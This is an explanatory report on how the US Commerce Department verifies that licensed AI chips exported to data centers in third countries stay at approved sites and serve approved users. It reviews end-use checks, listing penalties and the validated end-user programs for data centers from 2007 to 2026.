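# End-use verification of licensed AI data centers in third countries

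## What has to be verified, and by whom

End-use verification of AI data centers means checking that advanced AI chips exported with US permission stay in the data center that US officials approved and serve only the users they allowed. It matters most in third countries, meaning countries other than the United States and the places the controls aim to keep chips from, chiefly China. Promises made before the sale have to be checked afterwards, in a foreign company's building and on a foreign government's territory.

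An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. A common one is Nvidia's H100, which Nvidia designed for servers and data center racks, so it has no display socket. A server holds four or eight H100s, and each can draw up to 700 watts, according to Nvidia's specifications. A large data center holds thousands of these chips, and its operator often rents them to customers who use them remotely.

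The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports and enforces export controls. Its reasons for controlling AI chips are mainly military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that AI models trained on the controlled chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage and disinformation. All of these harms come from computation, and someone in Shenzhen can use a chip in Malaysia remotely. Counting the chips at a site therefore verifies less about their use than counting missile parts would.

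### Licenses, conditions and transfers

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use, as BIS explains in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers*. A license permits a particular transaction, with a specified item, quantity and buyer. BIS can attach conditions, such as where the chips must stay or what the buyer must report.

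Morgan Lewis' law firm guide, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), gives two examples of license conditions. The US government announced that licenses for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of certain chips to China case by case, and it required recipients to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

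The EAR distinguish exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country, so an operator can transfer a chip without moving it. US-origin chips remain under US jurisdiction through every resale. Foreign direct product rules extend that jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, even if those goods never enter the United States. These rules matter for accelerators such as the H100, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

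To decide which chips to control, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100 runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit work, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The EAR formula uses the rate without sparsity. BIS adopted TPP in 2023 after companies complained that they could calculate its earlier measure in several ways. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the more tightly controlled of two classes, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The text of the EAR that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026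 required license applicants to state the total TPP of an order, which for 10,000 H100s is about 158 million.

### One data center, three ways to fail

The operator of a hypothetical data center in a third country has a license for 10,000 H100s, which fill 1,250 eight-chip servers in one building. The license requires that the chips stay there, that the operator keep control of them, and that no company headquartered in China use them. A verifier may want to know whether the chips are in the building, who controls them, and who uses their computing power. Any one of the license conditions can fail while the other two appear to hold.

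Suppose the operator trucks 250 of the servers across a border to a second site of its own, where electricity is cheaper. It still owns and runs them, and its customers are the same and probably notice nothing. Company records and customer accounts would pass inspection, but 2,000 chips have left the approved building in a reexport that BIS never licensed. Someone would have to count the servers, and preferably read their serial numbers, to detect the move.

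A transfer within the country can happen even if all 10,000 chips stay in their racks. For example, the operator might sign a long lease that gives the whole hall, including the administrator passwords, to a local firm with a parent company in Shanghai, which keeps serving the old customers. An inspector would count 1,250 servers and find a familiar customer list. But a different company now decides who gets to use the machines, so the end user has changed. The evidence is in the lease and the share register, possibly behind several holding companies.

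An AI developer in Beijing could also rent 6,000 of the chips through a reseller in another country, without the chips moving or the operator changing. This is remote access, the use of chips over a network without taking possession of them. The racks and ownership papers would still match what BIS approved, and the customer file would show only the reseller. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS gave this route as the reason for its November 2026 control on remote access. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

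The answers also become outdated at different speeds. A careful count of servers stays informative for a while, because moving 250 of them takes trucks and some days of work, but the customer using them can change in minutes. An annual visit might be a reasonable check on whether the servers are still there, but it is nearly useless for checking who uses them unless the visitor can also examine records from the months in between.

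### Who can look

BIS has legal authority over the chips and, where there is a license, an application naming the buyer and the quantity, but it has little physical presence abroad. It posts export control officers overseas, including in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where it also works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. An officer generally needs the host government's cooperation to visit a site. Once inside, the officer can count chips and compare serial numbers with shipping papers, but can learn little about who is using the chips.

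Unlike BIS, the host government can use its own law to search premises, pull customs declarations and company filings, and question directors. It may be reluctant to use these powers, even if it has a reason to keep Washington's trust. Malaysia, for example, has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warned that tighter scrutiny of AI chips could slow the sector.

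The seller knows what it shipped and to what address, and it may hear from the buyer again when something needs repair. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs for sellers. Morgan Lewis lists several, including a customer who will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered, a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips, and a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also wanted extra scrutiny of sites of 10 megawatts or more. The invented data center would probably qualify, because its chips draw up to 7 megawatts and the rest of the servers and the cooling need more. The power test seems useful because it can expose a buyer who never meant to install the chips. But the seller applies it before delivery and has a commercial interest in the buyer passing.

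The operator sees the most, including the racks, login records and invoices, but not everything. Nvidia's H100 allows up to seven customers to share one chip in isolation from each other. Its "confidential computing" feature shields a customer's data from other software on the machine, including the layer the operator uses to divide the machine among customers. An operator may therefore know who pays and how much computing they use without being able to read what they compute.

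The operator reporting to BIS is also the party under inspection, so its report is useful roughly to the extent that somebody else can test it. Morgan Lewis tells its clients not to take "false comfort" in self-certifications, since recent enforcement cases show that a signed statement does not outweigh other signs of a violation.

An outside auditor with access to the racks, the contracts and the customer accounts could in principle verify location, control and use together. But an auditor can see only what its contract allows. If the operator pays the auditor and chooses the scope, the audit may well exclude a reseller's customers. A private auditor also can't compel a reseller in another country to answer.

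### Where a license was required before November 2026

Everything so far assumes a license with conditions. For much of the world there was none.

BIS first controlled these chips for China in October 2022 and extended the controls to Macau in January 2023. From November 17, 2023, it required a license for a much longer list of destinations, made up of those in the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 except any also in A:5 or A:6, which contain close US partners. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. The longer list included Armenia, Bahrain and Cambodia, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes. It also included the UAE, which was then in D:4.

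BIS reviewed applications for most destinations outside D:5 and Macau with a presumption of approval. On paper, the license requirement for a data center in the Gulf therefore served more to let BIS learn about the project and set terms than to block it.

The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. A buyer located elsewhere still needed a license if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

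In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did, but it did not repeal the text until November 19, 2026. During that year and a half, sellers who disregarded the requirement took some risk because, as Morgan Lewis pointed out in February 2026, the government could still decide to enforce it.

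From May 2025 BIS in effect enforced the 2023 map, which covered the D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations, with the same exceptions, and companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they were located. The headquarters rule caused enough confusion that BIS had to confirm it in guidance on May 31, 2026. In the same guidance, BIS told bona fide data center operators they did not have to stop using chips they already had. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 but still required licenses there, except for government agencies and approved companies.

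Malaysia and Singapore were not in any of the listed groups. Leaving aside the dormant 2025 requirement, a data center there with a Malaysian or American owner could order 10,000 H100s without anyone applying to BIS. BIS therefore had no approved building, approved quantity or agreed list of users.

The EAR still applied to the chips. Sending them on to China required a license, and so did selling them to a local Chinese-owned firm. BIS could also ask to visit, but an inspector would have had very little to compare the racks with. If the inspector had found 8,000 chips where the invoices showed 10,000, the operator could have answered that it had sold the rest to a company in Kuala Lumpur. That sale would have been lawful unless the company had a Chinese parent or intended a prohibited use, and the inspector would have had to repeat the check at the company's site. This gap lasted until November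 19, 2026, when BIS extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

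## Inspections and trusted end users before AI data centers, 2004 to 2023

When BIS began to control AI chips in October 2022, it already inspected exports abroad through end-use checks, in which a US official visits the foreign buyer. A pre-license check takes place before BIS decides on a license, mainly to test whether the buyer is a genuine and reliable business. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, 1,786 of the 1,840 checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025 were post-shipment verifications. Since 2007, BIS had also been able to approve a foreign company in advance as a validated end user (VEU) and then review its records over time instead of licensing each sale.

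### How a check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts end-use checks. The audit covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but the steps it describes are BIS's general procedure.

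An export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky-looking exports to check, and a supervisor approves the choice. BIS's yearly targeting strategy gives priority to sensitive goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern. Specialists may also choose exports that needed no license, so they could pick a shipment of H100s to Malaysia even though nobody had applied to BIS for a license.

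Some export licenses require a visit after shipment, called a post-shipment verification. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials going to China. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), the Commerce Department approved 1,466 of these licenses in fiscal years 2002 through 2007, and 903 of them, about 62 percent, required one. Commerce did not let GAO publish how many of the visits took place.

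In practice, specialists chose cases rather haphazardly. Most of those interviewed by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not know about the targeting strategy or did not use it. One searched for transactions 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. The specialists worked through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, because BIS's case software was built to track investigations and could not flag risky shipments. They received rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email.

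Once a supervisor has approved the case, the specialist notifies the host government, the company or both, and the visiting officer arranges a date through the US embassy, so the buyer usually has some warning. That probably matters little for a machine bolted to a factory floor, but more for servers, which can be moved by truck.

The degree of host-government consent required varies by country. According to GAO, China restricted the number and scope of visits until China and the United States signed a classified End Use Visit Understanding in 2004. For many licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the exporter also had to obtain an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The statement listed the importer, end user, intended use, quantity and value, and was meant to make later visits easier.

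Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the license and its conditions, the export declaration, the invoice or purchase order, and the air waybill or bill of lading. A product description and photographs also help. BIS does not require any of these, but an officer without the papers has less to check the goods against.

The visitor is usually an export control officer posted in the region. BIS also sends special agents from the United States to countries outside the officers' areas, under its Sentinel program. Under Commerce's guidelines, as GAO reported them, the visitor was to physically inspect the goods or check records of what had happened to them, verify that the goods were at the specified facility, confirm that the buyer used them for the purpose on the license, and write down any evasive answers. The visitor can match a machine to an invoice by its serial number, and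 can get some idea from the premises of whether the company does the business it claims. It is harder to establish how the machine is used, because an officer can watch it run but much of the information about what it makes and for whom comes from the buyer.

The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist is supposed to enter the result in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The counts below cover the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus.

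| Rating | Meaning | What BIS should do next | Checks, fiscal 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer uses the goods as the license and the EAR allow | Nothing further | 544 |
| Unfavorable | The officer found signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Add the parties to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the parties to the watch list and consider them for the public Unverified List | 94 |

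Record-keeping was poor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of these checks in detail and found that specialists had left shipping records or other evidence out of the case system for 111 of them. When the auditors asked, the specialists produced more documents for 79 of the 111. For seven, they could not find any supporting documents, not even the trip report. Supervisors therefore often settled ratings from a summary, without the photographs or shipping papers behind it. This could be a serious weakness in checks on a data center, because the serial numbers one officer records are the natural baseline for the next officer's visit.

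BIS did not always follow up bad results either. It opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks. Of the parties in the 94 unverified checks, it never put 15 on the watch list, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. BIS took 706 days to add one party. It blamed the workload at the height of the Russia sanctions. That is plausible, since it carried out almost three times as many of these checks in 2023 as in 2022.

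### When a company or its government blocks the check

An officer may be unable to complete a check because the buyer is no longer at its address, the buyer cannot produce the goods, or the host government will not schedule the visit. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives all three as grounds for putting a company on the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. BIS does not have to show that the company did anything wrong.

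The list began as guidance warning exporters about customers that officials had been unable to visit (BIS, 2002). By 2022 a listing had legal effects. Sellers could no longer ship to a listed company under license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without a license. They also had to get a statement from the company before any sale that needed no license, and file export data with the government for every shipment of physical goods.

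The Entity List is harsher. BIS uses it for companies that it believes have acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests, and anyone selling them the goods listed in their entry needs a license. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

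On October 7, 2022, the day it announced the first AI chip controls, BIS linked the Unverified List to the Entity List with two 60-day deadlines. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the policy. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the check still has not happened 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. A company could go from no listing to the Entity List in little more than four months because its government prevented a check. BIS's rule explicitly allows a listing for circumstances outside the company's control.

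BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List that day, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine others whose legitimacy it had confirmed. The deadlines produced their first results in December 2022, when BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not cooperated with checks. LexBlog described these as the first such listings under the new rule. At the same time, BIS took 27 companies off the Unverified List after successful checks, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022). BIS credited a change in the Chinese government's cooperation, and Matthew Axelrod, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, said the policy was "yielding results".

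The timing supports Axelrod. China had long delayed checks, but many of them went ahead within about two months of a credible threat to Chinese companies. Russia was already under severe export controls, so its government had much less to lose by refusing.

The threat should also work on an established data center operator in a friendly country, which will want the next generation of chips and would press its government to let the officer in. It is less likely to work on a shell company set up to receive one large shipment. BIS also has to carry out the threat. It added parties to the Unverified List in only eight of the 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. One officer reported that a supposed buyer in Hong Kong had not replied to BIS and had no premises there, and recommended listing it. Nobody at BIS nominated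 the company, and supervisors attributed the lapse to staff turnover. The 60-day deadlines did not necessarily apply when the company itself was missing, but the lapse suggests that BIS struggled to use even the milder list consistently.

### Eleven officers

BIS told the auditors that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, three of them opened in 2022. Two special agents based in the United States made the Sentinel trips. Each officer covers a region, not just the host country. The posts have included Beijing and Hong Kong, where GAO interviewed officers for its 2008 review, and the UAE. BIS still had 11 officers in 2025, according to a summary of a House bill on congress.wiki (2025). The bill would have BIS place at least 20 at US embassies and consulates. GAO counted 585 funded positions in the whole bureau in fiscal year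 2024, up from 403 in 2013.

BIS recorded a total of 2,988 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In 2024 its officers carried out more than 1,400 in 60 countries, according to the same bill on congress.wiki. The latest available total is for 2025, with 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Officers abroad did about 88 percent of those, or roughly 1,620. With 11 officers, that is about 147 checks each, which leaves less than two working days per check, including travel and the report.

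BIS does not publish how many of these checks concerned AI chips, so nobody outside the government can say how many data centers officers visited in 2025. The BIS annual report does not break the checks down by type of goods, although elsewhere it treats chip smuggling as a priority.

Pre-license checks were especially rare. BIS made 54 in fiscal year 2025 and processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly one check for every 560 applications. For most applications, BIS therefore relied on documents and intelligence to decide whether the buyer was genuine.

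The auditors complained that officers check less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS objected that most US exports, such as farm products, fall outside its jurisdiction or pose little security risk. The objection is fair, because the share of risky shipments of controlled goods that officers check would be more useful, but neither side gave that figure. The auditors also asked BIS to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS declined, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks in its performance plan.

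BIS also pointed out that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks ended without a favorable rating, and took this as a sign that the checks work. The figure is right, but most of those results were "unverified", meaning that the officer could not finish the check. Specialists had also picked the cases because they looked suspicious, so the rate is weak evidence about buyers in general.

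Congress gave BIS $44 million more for fiscal year 2026, and BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). For 2027, BIS has asked for a further $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team.

### Validated end users, from 2007

BIS introduced the VEU program for China in June 2007, partly to spend less of its limited staff time on buyers it already knew. An ordinary license let an exporter ship specified goods to one recipient and generally lasted two years. VEU status was granted to the recipient instead, and any US supplier could ship eligible goods to that company's approved sites without a license. The status lasted until the US government revoked it.

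Applicants needed a record of civilian business and compliance with US rules. They had to list the goods they wanted and the sites that would receive them, and agree to visits by US officials. Commerce examined each applicant's ownership, its licensing history and whether the goods suited its business, and asked the intelligence agencies about it. The interagency committee then had to approve the company unanimously, but could revoke the company's status by majority vote.

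BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, Hua Hong NEC and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), then the most advanced chipmaker in China. BIS knew all five well from past licenses, so it made no visits before approving them. Together they had imported about $54.3 million of licensed US goods in 2006, or 18 percent of China's total, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson. BIS had also made companies in India eligible shortly before these approvals.

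In return, the companies certified that they would use the goods only at the approved sites and for civilian purposes. They had to keep records, but they did not have to send regular reports unless Commerce told them to. Commerce set further terms for each company in a confidential letter, which could include reporting duties, limits on what the company made with the equipment, and rules for screening its customers. Some companies would have systems for tracking orders, so that US officials could verify customer lists during a visit.

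GAO described three layers of review. Commerce reviewed each company every six months, using public data, the company's own reports, intelligence and its enforcement records. Once a company began receiving goods under the program, Commerce also compared US customs data and exporters' records every six months. If these reviews raised concerns, the committee could order an on-site review, which was supposed to go deeper than an ordinary end-use check. Commerce called the ability to conduct meaningful on-site reviews critical to its long-term support for the program.

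### GAO's review of the program in China

GAO worked on its review from October 2007 to September 2008. Its staff studied the rules and licensing data, visited the three approved semiconductor companies, and interviewed Chinese officials and the US export control officers in Beijing and Hong Kong.

The companies that BIS approved as validated end users had agreed to on-site reviews, but the Chinese government had not. In October 2007, the month BIS approved the first companies, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies in China from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission, so BIS could not rely on a company's agreement alone. The ministry also asked Washington to approve no more validated end users until the two governments had agreed on terms.

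Commerce tried to use the 2004 understanding as a stopgap, but it relied on End-User Statements, which the VEU rules did not require. In April 2008, Commerce therefore asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. One company said some suppliers were still using their old licenses to avoid the extra paperwork. GAO mentioned only one request for an on-site review, and the two governments had agreed to postpone the review while they negotiated.

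Even with permission to visit companies, Commerce had only draft procedures for choosing which ones to visit and no written procedures for conducting the visits. The export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she did not know of any procedures for conducting them. By June 2008, only one of the three semiconductor companies had received anything under the program, and about 94 percent of chipmaking equipment exports to China still went under licenses. GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program until it had an agreement with China and procedures for the visits.

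Commerce disagreed, saying that the 2004 understanding already covered every export control inspection in China, including those of validated end users, and that it wanted a new agreement only to spare companies the paperwork. It said that its general procedures for end-use checks would be enough and that it would tailor guidance to each company. It also objected to the word "trusted", which GAO said Commerce's own officials had used.

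GAO accepted that the understanding might allow reviews and amended its report, but it kept the recommendation. GAO seems to have had the stronger argument, because Commerce had identified a legal route to an inspection but, more than a year after launching the program, could not cite an inspection that had used it. Commerce was still publicly defending the program in December 2008, when BIS's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008) denied that the program gave companies access to strategic military equipment.

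BIS kept VEU status available in China for years afterwards. It removed three facilities there from the program only at the end of 2025, after it came to regard license-free equipment shipments to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China as a loophole.

### Why AI chips are harder to inspect

Chipmaking equipment suits this kind of inspection fairly well. The machines are large and delicate, moving one usually takes specialist engineers, and removing one leaves a visible gap in the production line. If an officer finds the right machine at the right address, it will probably still be there a month later.

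The 10,000 H100s in the hypothetical data center sit in 1,250 servers. If an officer needed five minutes to find each server, read its serial number and compare it with the invoice, the full count would take about 104 hours, or 13 working days. The average check in 2025 had to fit into less than two working days. The count would also cover only the servers. To see the chips, someone would have to open the machines. Otherwise the officer would have to accept the serial numbers that the operator's software reports. The officer could check a sample of the servers, but might miss a small removal. The old guidelines would also have let the officer inspect records instead of goods, which is quicker, but the operator may have written those records.

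The sums are also much larger. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. That is about 46 times the value of what the first five validated end users imported under license in 2006. A smuggler with that much money involved can afford to stage an inspection visit with a rented hall, convincing invoices and a coached manager.

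Remote use is the hardest problem for the method. Specialists choose cases mainly by looking for suspicious exports in shipping and license records. If a company in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia, no goods cross a border and there may be no new license application, so the rental may not appear in those records. An intelligence report or a tip might reveal it. A visit may not help much either. An inspector at a chip factory can examine stock and delivery papers, because the factory takes about two months to make its product and then has to deliver it, but a cloud customer receives its results over the network, which leaves no stock or delivery papers to examine.

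The VEU program fits AI data centers better in this respect because it covered a company's customers and records over months or years. But in 2007 BIS could start with companies it had licensed for years, while a firm founded to run AI data centers may have almost no history to examine. BIS opened the program to data centers anyway in autumn 2024 (*Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, 2024).

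## The Data Center Validated End-User program, 2024 to 2026

After BIS widened its chip controls in November 2023, a data center operator in the Gulf could expect approval for most purchases of advanced chips, but each sale still needed its own license. A large data center takes deliveries over months or years, so its suppliers might have to file many applications for the same site. On October 2, 2024, BIS extended validated end-user status to data centers through the Data Center Validated End-User program (Data Center VEU), so that sellers could ship to approved sites without separate licenses. In return, the operator would give US officials access to its customer list, records and buildings.

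BIS kept this version for 103 days. In January 2025, BIS replaced it with a much larger one as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it later declined to enforce and then rescinded. The program therefore provides very little evidence of how operators behave. Its text is more useful, because BIS had to specify what it would want from a foreign operator it trusted and how much of that it would accept on the operator's word.

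### The October 2024 rule

BIS built the program on the one it had run for factories in China and India since 2007, which it renamed General VEU. Under the rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2024), a data center could qualify in any destination where the chips needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5. Eligible destinations included the UAE but not Malaysia or Singapore, where most buyers needed no license. BIS did not exclude Macau, although its chip controls treated Macau like China. This was probably an oversight, since the January 2025 version excluded Macau by name.

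An approved operator could receive, without a license, almost anything on the Commerce Control List (the EAR's list of controlled goods, software and technology) that its data center needed. BIS excluded the list's military "600 series" and items it controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

The operator could use the chips only at its own facilities in the authorized country. It could move them to another site there only if BIS had approved the site and the same company ran it. It could not make any other transfer within the country, and it needed separate permission to send chips abroad. These rules were stricter than those for factories under General VEU, which allowed transfers within a country.

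The transfer limits cover two of the three failures in the hypothetical data center with 10,000 H100s. The limits would bar the operator from trucking 250 servers across a border and from leasing the whole hall to a firm with a parent in Shanghai. They would not stop a Beijing developer from renting chips through a reseller, so BIS had to address that through conditions on each approval.

The program was voluntary, and BIS expected ten applications. An operator that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licenses, and the refusal created no new license requirement.

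### What an applicant had to disclose

An operator had to describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business it did with governments or armed forces. It also had to disclose dealings with companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, which covers companies that BIS considers military users. BIS added several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists to these two in its explanation of the rule.

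Operators also had to list current and potential customers on the application, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented them from doing so. A confidentiality law in the host country might therefore remove the disclosure that bears most directly on remote access, although BIS could respond by refusing the application.

Most of the remaining disclosures concerned security. For each site, the operator had to explain how it controlled entry to the building and access to the machines, including access by its own staff. It had to supply plans for cybersecurity, logging activity, vetting personnel and investigating incidents, describe its network, and name its service providers. A cloud company also had to explain how it identified its tenants.

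The operator had to estimate how much computing power each intended use required. This estimate may be the most useful item for a verifier, because BIS can compare it with the order. If the named customers need 3,000 H100s and the operator wants 10,000, an official can ask who will use the other 7,000.

BIS was less careful about the supply chain. In its explanation, it asked for a plan to keep out "prohibited technology" and prohibited vendors, but the binding text covers all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. Read literally, that could include even a power cable. The January 2025 version was narrower and covered mainly advanced chips, advanced networking equipment, and telecommunications equipment that US regulators had already listed as a security risk.

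BIS estimated that the paperwork would take 29.4 minutes per submission. It took this figure from ordinary license applications, and no operator could have written a cybersecurity plan in that time. BIS also treated everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact, so the operator had to report any material change promptly, even while BIS was still considering it.

### Four departments and a host government

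Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would decide on each application, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. They sat on the End-User Review Committee, which had also handled the 2007 program, and BIS did not change the committee's procedures. Approval still had to be unanimous, so any one department could block an operator's application.

The committee would weigh the operator's record on export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent both diversion and misuse of its computing power. It would also consider the host country's own export controls, and it could require a visit by officials before approval.

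BIS also told interested companies that their host government would need to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be used safely and securely. This requirement looks like a lesson from China, where the first validated end users had agreed to inspections in 2007 but the Chinese government had not. It only partly addressed that problem, because BIS did not specify that the assurances had to guarantee entry for US inspectors, so a government could promise secure use in general terms and still delay a visit.

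The operator itself had to agree to on-site reviews. These were broader than the usual end-use check, because BIS wanted them to guard against misuse of computing power as well as diversion of chips. Officials could also demand the records behind the operator's reports, which were due every January 15 and July 15. Depending on the terms of the approval, a report would include:

- the current inventory of goods received under the program
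- when each delivery arrived and who received it
- how the operator was using its computing power
- the current customers and what each of them used

BIS would set the remaining terms in an approval letter. Examples included barring access by people who worked for companies or countries of concern, and barring the supply of computing power above a "prohibited threshold" to those companies or countries. The rule gave no number for the threshold, so each letter would presumably have set its own.

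Those conditions went further than the general law at the time, limiting remote access by agreement two years before BIS limited it by regulation. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An ordinary operator could therefore rent its chips to a company in Beijing without a license, but a validated operator could lose its status for doing so.

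BIS acknowledged that the new program had more barriers to entry than the old one. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, promised that it would "rigorously vet applicants".

### The January 2025 version

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips worldwide, which gave operators in places like Malaysia and Singapore their first reason to seek validated status. BIS split the program into two authorizations.

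A universal validated end user could build data centers in every country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, but only companies headquartered in the United States or a short list of close allies could apply. A national validated end user received approval for one country at a time. Companies based almost anywhere outside Macau and D:5 could apply for national status, as long as the operator owned its advanced computing capacity, according to a Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

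The notice also gave exporters a separate code for each authorization, to enter in the electronic declaration they file for goods leaving the United States. The codes would have let BIS identify every direct shipment to a validated data center and compare the total with the operator's own count. Chips shipped straight from a factory in Asia to the data center would not have appeared in those declarations.

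BIS set out the operators' duties in guidelines, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces in full. A company outside the allied group could get a national authorization only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government withdrew, BIS could revoke the company's status and stop universal validated end users from operating in the host country. A host government that withdrew would therefore also have put the plans of American and allied companies at risk.

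A universal validated end user had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country. BIS could respond by requiring a license or adding conditions. The notice period would have given officials time to record the serial numbers before the servers left, which is much easier than looking for them later.

The guidelines let operators rent out chips remotely for inference, which means running a finished model. BIS would prohibit this only if it placed the same restriction on data centers in the United States. Operators needed BIS's permission, however, to train the most powerful controlled AI models in countries outside the allied group or for customers headquartered outside it. BIS defined those models by the computing power used to train them, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Operators also had to refuse military and intelligence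 customers from China, along with any use that other parts of the EAR prohibited. Within these limits, a commercial company in Beijing could have rented chips to run its models.

That distinction would have been hard to enforce. An operator can see that a customer used 6,000 chips for two months but may not know whether the customer was training a model or running one, especially if the customer used Nvidia's confidential computing. Billing records could at least rule out small customers, since a company that rented 50 chips for a week could not have trained one of the largest models.

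### The caps for a company with one million H100s

Universal validated end users could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. BIS measured the total by adding up the TPP of all advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

Suppose a company based in an allied country owns chips equivalent to one million H100s. At roughly 15,800 TPP each, its total is about 15.8 billion TPP. The limits are then:

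All countries outside the allied group: 25% × 1,000,000 = 250,000 H100s, or about 4.0 billion TPP

Any one of those countries: 7% × 1,000,000 = 70,000 H100s, or about 1.1 billion TPP

The company could build at most seven data centers of 10,000 H100s each in Malaysia. To use its full allowance of 250,000, it would have to build in at least four countries, for example with 70,000 chips in each of three and 40,000 in a fourth. If it bought newer chips with twice the TPP, each would count as two H100s, so its limit in Malaysia would fall to 35,000 chips.

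An American company of the same size also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could have up to 500,000 H100s abroad, with no more than 250,000 of them outside the allied group.

The limits were percentages, so they rose as the company grew. To go from 70,000 to 80,000 H100s in Malaysia, the company would have to add around 143,000 chips overall, for a total of about 1.14 million. This rewarded building at home, presumably by design.

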